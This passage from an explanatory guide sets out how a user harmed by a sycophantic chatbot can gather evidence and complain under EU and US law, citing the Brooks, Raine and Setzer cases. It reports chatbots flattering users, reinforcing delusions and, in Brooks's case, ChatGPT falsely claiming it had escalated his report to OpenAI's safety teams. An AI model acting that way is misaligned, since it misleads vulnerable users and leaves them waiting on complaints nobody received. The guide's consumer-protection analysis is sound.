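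Lawyers in the US often work for a share of the award, so serious injuries are worth pursuing but small losses aren't. In most of Europe, the losing side also pays at least part of the winner's legal costs. If the feed leads Jonas to bet an extra €90 a month and he loses a tenth of what he bets, it costs him €108 a year, which could be less than a lawyer charges for the first hour.

He could reduce the cost by joining a collective action or, for a small cross-border claim, by representing himself, as Mekić did against X. His best claim would be over marketing the bookmaker sent after he objected, using the same right O'Carroll used against Meta. He could ask for an order to stop the marketing without showing that the emails made him bet.

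## Recourse against chatbots and AI companions

In the social media trials, the claimants' lawyers had to separate an app's design from the posts other people put on it. This is less of a problem with chatbots, because the company's own language model generates the replies. But each reply is new and exists only in one user's account, so researchers and regulators cannot look it up as they could a betting clip.

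Suppose Jonas has also been discussing his betting with a chatbot since September. It has repeatedly called his method "disciplined", and he has raised his stakes. He now suspects it would have praised almost any method.

### Where the influence comes from

| Source | Who can change it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company that developed the model | Only the replies |
| Memory | The user and the company that runs the app | Saved notes, if the app displays them |
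| Hidden instructions | The company that runs the app | Usually nothing |

Training can make a model agree with people too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

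Memory consists of notes or extracts from earlier conversations that the app adds to later ones. If the app has stored a note that Jonas has a successful betting method, it may treat that as fact in its next answer.

Hidden instructions are text that the company running the app puts ahead of the user's conversation. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's hidden instructions and then published them. Users had seen the replies but could not have worked out the cause.

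The company Jonas should write to depends on the source of the chatbot's behavior. If a chatbot on the bookmaker's website runs on another company's model and keeps mentioning free bets, the bookmaker's instructions are the most likely cause. If a general assistant praises his method even with memory off, the cause is more likely its training, which only the developer can change.

### The conversation as evidence

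Many chatbots let users export their conversations. The exported file is a better record than TikTok's viewing history because it contains the full text of what both the user and the chatbot wrote.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no previous mental illness, spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT in 2025, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025). He came to believe that he had made a mathematical breakthrough and that the technology underpinning the world was in imminent danger. Fortune (2025) reports that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him stop believing this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole transcript and ran 200 of ChatGPT's messages through automated tests that OpenAI had helped develop. More than 85% of the sampled messages showed "unwavering agreement" with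 Brooks.

Jonas could likewise count the replies that praised his method and check whether the praise came before or after he raised his stakes. But an export does not normally contain the hidden instructions, and a model's name may not identify the exact version. The flattering GPT-4o update had the same name as the versions before and after it.

He can also repeat a question under different conditions, which he could not do with last month's feed. Suppose he describes his method in ten new chats with memory on and ten with memory off, and the chatbot praises it in eight of the chats with memory and three of those without. If memory made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 7% of the time, so memory is a plausible but unproven cause. He could then describe an obviously bad method, such as doubling the stake after every loss. If the chatbot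 praises that too, its praise for his own method is weak evidence that the method is good.

Such a test cannot reproduce an influence that built up over weeks of conversation, as it did for Brooks. It may also come too late, since companies replace their models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Asking a chatbot why it gave an answer is not a reliable way to find out. A Wall Street Journal headline said ChatGPT had "admitted" worsening the delusions of Jacob Irwin, who later sued OpenAI. But a model that tends to agree with people may produce such an admission for anyone who suggests it, whether or not it is true.

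### Feedback buttons, settings and support desks

When Brooks realised that his discovery was false, he told ChatGPT that he needed to report what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and repeatedly told him that it had alerted the safety teams. These claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not file such reports, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. A user who believed ChatGPT might have waited weeks for an answer to a complaint that nobody had received.

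Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support desk himself. All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions* reports that he got several automated messages before he reached a person. A human reply was only part of the recourse he needed. He also needed someone who could examine the conversation and explain or change what had gone wrong.

The thumbs-down button is quicker, but the company uses it to collect ratings, so Jonas could press it under every flattering reply without anyone contacting him. If he wants a response, he should write to the support desk with the date, the exact words and the link to the conversation, and keep a copy outside the app.

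Little public evidence shows how often people who complain of manipulation or dependence get a useful answer. FedScoop obtained complaints about chatbots sent to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), some of which alleged that customer support was absent. These complaints show that some users turned to a government agency because they could not reach the company, but not how often support fails, since people who did get help had less reason to write to the FTC.

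Changing an app's settings can help, and users can do it without waiting for anyone to reply. ChatGPT, for example, lets users view and delete saved memories, switch memory off, or start a temporary chat that does not use it. Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete the memories saved from it, so Jonas should check both. He can also add a standing instruction, such as "Point out the risks whenever I discuss betting". An option to make the model less flattering would help him most, but it may not exist.

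Under the GDPR, he can also request his data and object to some uses of it. The request may reveal notes or inferences that the export leaves out, though the company might refuse to disclose its hidden instructions, claiming they are trade secrets.

### The ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act comes closer to Jonas's complaint than the laws on feeds do. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to change what people do. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out what has to be true for the ban to apply:

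- The system uses one of these techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort behavior.
- It does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- This causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Because of the word "effect", nobody at a chatbot company needs to have planned for Jonas to bet more. DLA Piper reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as requiring only that the system itself use a manipulative technique, not that a person intend to deceive. But the guidelines are not binding, and a company could argue that flattery is a fault in its model, not a "purposefully manipulative" technique. This defence would be weaker if the company had measured the flattery and kept the model because people used it more.

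A complaint about a few extra euros would probably fall below the harm threshold. If Jonas lost his savings after the chatbot had assured him for weeks that his method could not fail, he could plausibly claim significant harm. As with the feed, he would still have to show that he would have decided differently without those assurances, and no one can observe what he would have done.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the two bans as complementary. A chatbot that pushed loans on people who had mentioned their debts might fall under both. Breaches of Article 5 carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

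### Knowing that it is an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is already obvious. It covers a bookmaker's chatbot called Emma if customers might take it for an employee. Breaching Article 50 carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, as do most breaches of the Act outside Article 5.

The notice keeps people from mistaking a chatbot for a human. It would not have helped Brooks, who knew he was using ChatGPT, and it would not help Jonas either. People can become attached to a chatbot, or trust its judgement too much, even when they know what it is.

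### When the rules apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems shortly before most of the Act was due to apply, but it kept the duty to tell people when they are interacting with a chatbot.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to disclose a chatbot, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 |
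| Right to complain, Article 85 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Right to an explanation, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Main rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

### Complaining under the AI Act

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to the responsible authority. They do not have to show that the breach affected them.

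Since the amendments took effect in July 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has supervised most of the best-known chatbots. It alone supervises most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. Complaints about ChatGPT or Gemini therefore go to the AI Office, while complaints about a companion app that uses another company's model, or about the bookmaker's chatbot, generally go to a national authority.

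The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* explains what to submit. Jonas must give his name and contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged breach. He can write in any official EU language and attach documents. He might write:

"Between 3 and 28 November the chatbot called my betting method sound in 41 of 46 replies, although I had told it I had lost €600. I believe these replies breach Article 5(1)(a). I attach the full conversations."

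He then receives a reference number, and the AI Office tells him if the complaint is outside its remit. Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints into account in their work, but it sets no deadline and does not require them to give him a decision. He has stronger rights if he complains under the GDPR, including the right to sue an authority that does nothing.

The AI Office has stronger obligations to national authorities. If one asks it to look into a company, it must reply within four months, either saying it will act or explaining why not. Jonas could also send his evidence to his national authority and suggest that it make such a request. The authority does not have to do so, and it would need well-founded reasons to suspect a breach.

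A complaint could still prompt the AI Office to use powers he doesn't have. The Office can order a company to keep relevant data, give it access to a system and explain how that system works. It could use these powers to obtain the hidden instructions or find out what the company knew about flattery. It can also inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose fines.

Ordinary users cannot use the form to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55. According to PPC Land, the Commission has a separate channel for those complaints, reserved for companies that build products on someone else's model. The exclusion matters here because Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers counts harmful manipulation among them. Jonas can complain about the chatbot as a system but not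 about the developer's failure to study its model's risks.

### A right to an explanation that rarely applies to chatbots

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision about them. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that judges job applications or creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

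Jonas would have a much better case if an employer used a chatbot to reject his job application, because the rejection would be an organisation's decision about him rather than a chatbot's advice to him.

The amendments did not change Article 86, but they postponed until December 2027 the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then, and that nobody can therefore use the right yet. According to a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 is unlikely to have much practical effect even later, because its scope is narrow and the GDPR already provides a similar right.

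### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, it was the first generative AI service to come under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. Grok works inside X, which was already subject to those rules.

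OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with requirements to assess and reduce risks, including negative effects on users' mental wellbeing, as the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets out. It must also submit to independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish an archive of its adverts. The archive could soon help Jonas, because OpenAI announced this summer that it would open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe.

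These duties may not cover the conversations that affected him. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. Many conversations involve no web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not decided whether it is one.

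That argument is reasonable, because a person asking ChatGPT a question may not notice or care whether it searched the web. If the argument fails, OpenAI could assess how ChatGPT selects news sources without assessing conversations in which it flatters a user for weeks about a betting method.

The designation does not give Jonas a right to appeal. The DSA's rules on internal complaints and dispute settlement cover online platforms, not search engines, and a chatbot's reply is not a moderation decision anyway. He could complain to his national coordinator, who would probably pass it on to Ireland's coordinator or the Commission.

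### Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission

Anyone can go online to report a company to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers in the United States. The FTC does not resolve individual complaints, but it uses them to spot patterns and choose what to investigate.

Gizmodo asked the FTC for a year of complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. Many were about ordinary problems, such as cancelling a subscription or fake ChatGPT sites, and others described mental health crises. WIRED found about 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT between late 2022 and August 2025. In at least seven of them, people blamed ChatGPT for severe delusions, paranoia or emotional crises. An FTC spokesperson did not tell FedScoop whether the agency was using the complaints to investigate any AI service.

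Seven complaints reveal almost nothing about how common such crises are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure quoted by Santa Clara University. With 800 million weekly users, that was:

0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Neither figure measures harm that ChatGPT caused, since some people would have been ill or lonely anyway. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists who reported one case of new-onset psychosis in a chatbot user, wrote that it remains unclear how often chatbots cause psychosis and how often they worsen an existing illness. Even if the chatbot contributed in only one case in a thousand, that would be 560 people a week, far more than the complaints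 suggest.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots, make money from engagement, and limit harm to children and teenagers. The orders are part of a study that can lead to investigations or new rules but does not decide individual complaints. The study focuses on minors, so it does not directly address cases like Brooks's.

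### California's companion chatbot law

California has gone further by letting people sue under SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The law covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not normally cover the bookmaker's chatbot.

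The company must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

A person injured by a breach can ask a court to stop it and award their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal fees. The fees matter most for small claims like Jonas's. New York also requires companion apps to have a safety procedure and give regular reminders, but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

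However, the California law lets people sue only over breaches of the duties it contains, and it does not ban flattery or encouraging dependence. An early version of the bill would have restricted rewards designed to increase engagement, but legislators removed that part. If Jonas lived in California and the chatbot had displayed the required notices, he would have no claim under this law, however much the chatbot had encouraged his betting.

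### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

The first major case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. He had formed an intense attachment to a character on the company's app, Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined at that stage to accept this argument and let most of the claims proceed.

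In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. They did not publish the terms, and no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the deaths. Character Technologies had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations on its app. This change protected many people beyond the families who sued, but it does not apply to adults.

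In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. Their evidence includes his conversations with ChatGPT. In one reply, quoted by PolitiFact, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", while it was "still your friend". OpenAI responded that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A court would have to consider the whole record, which may support both sides.

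Seven more cases followed that November, including Brooks's. His amended complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and gave no warning. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which helped bring the case, published the complaint. On 3 February 2026 his case joined similar ones in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which lets one judge handle the questions they share, though each claimant still has to prove what happened to them.

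In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her allegations that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. She had no account through which to give feedback, delete memories or export the conversations. So unlike Brooks, who can show the court every message, she would probably need a court order to see her ex-boyfriend's messages.
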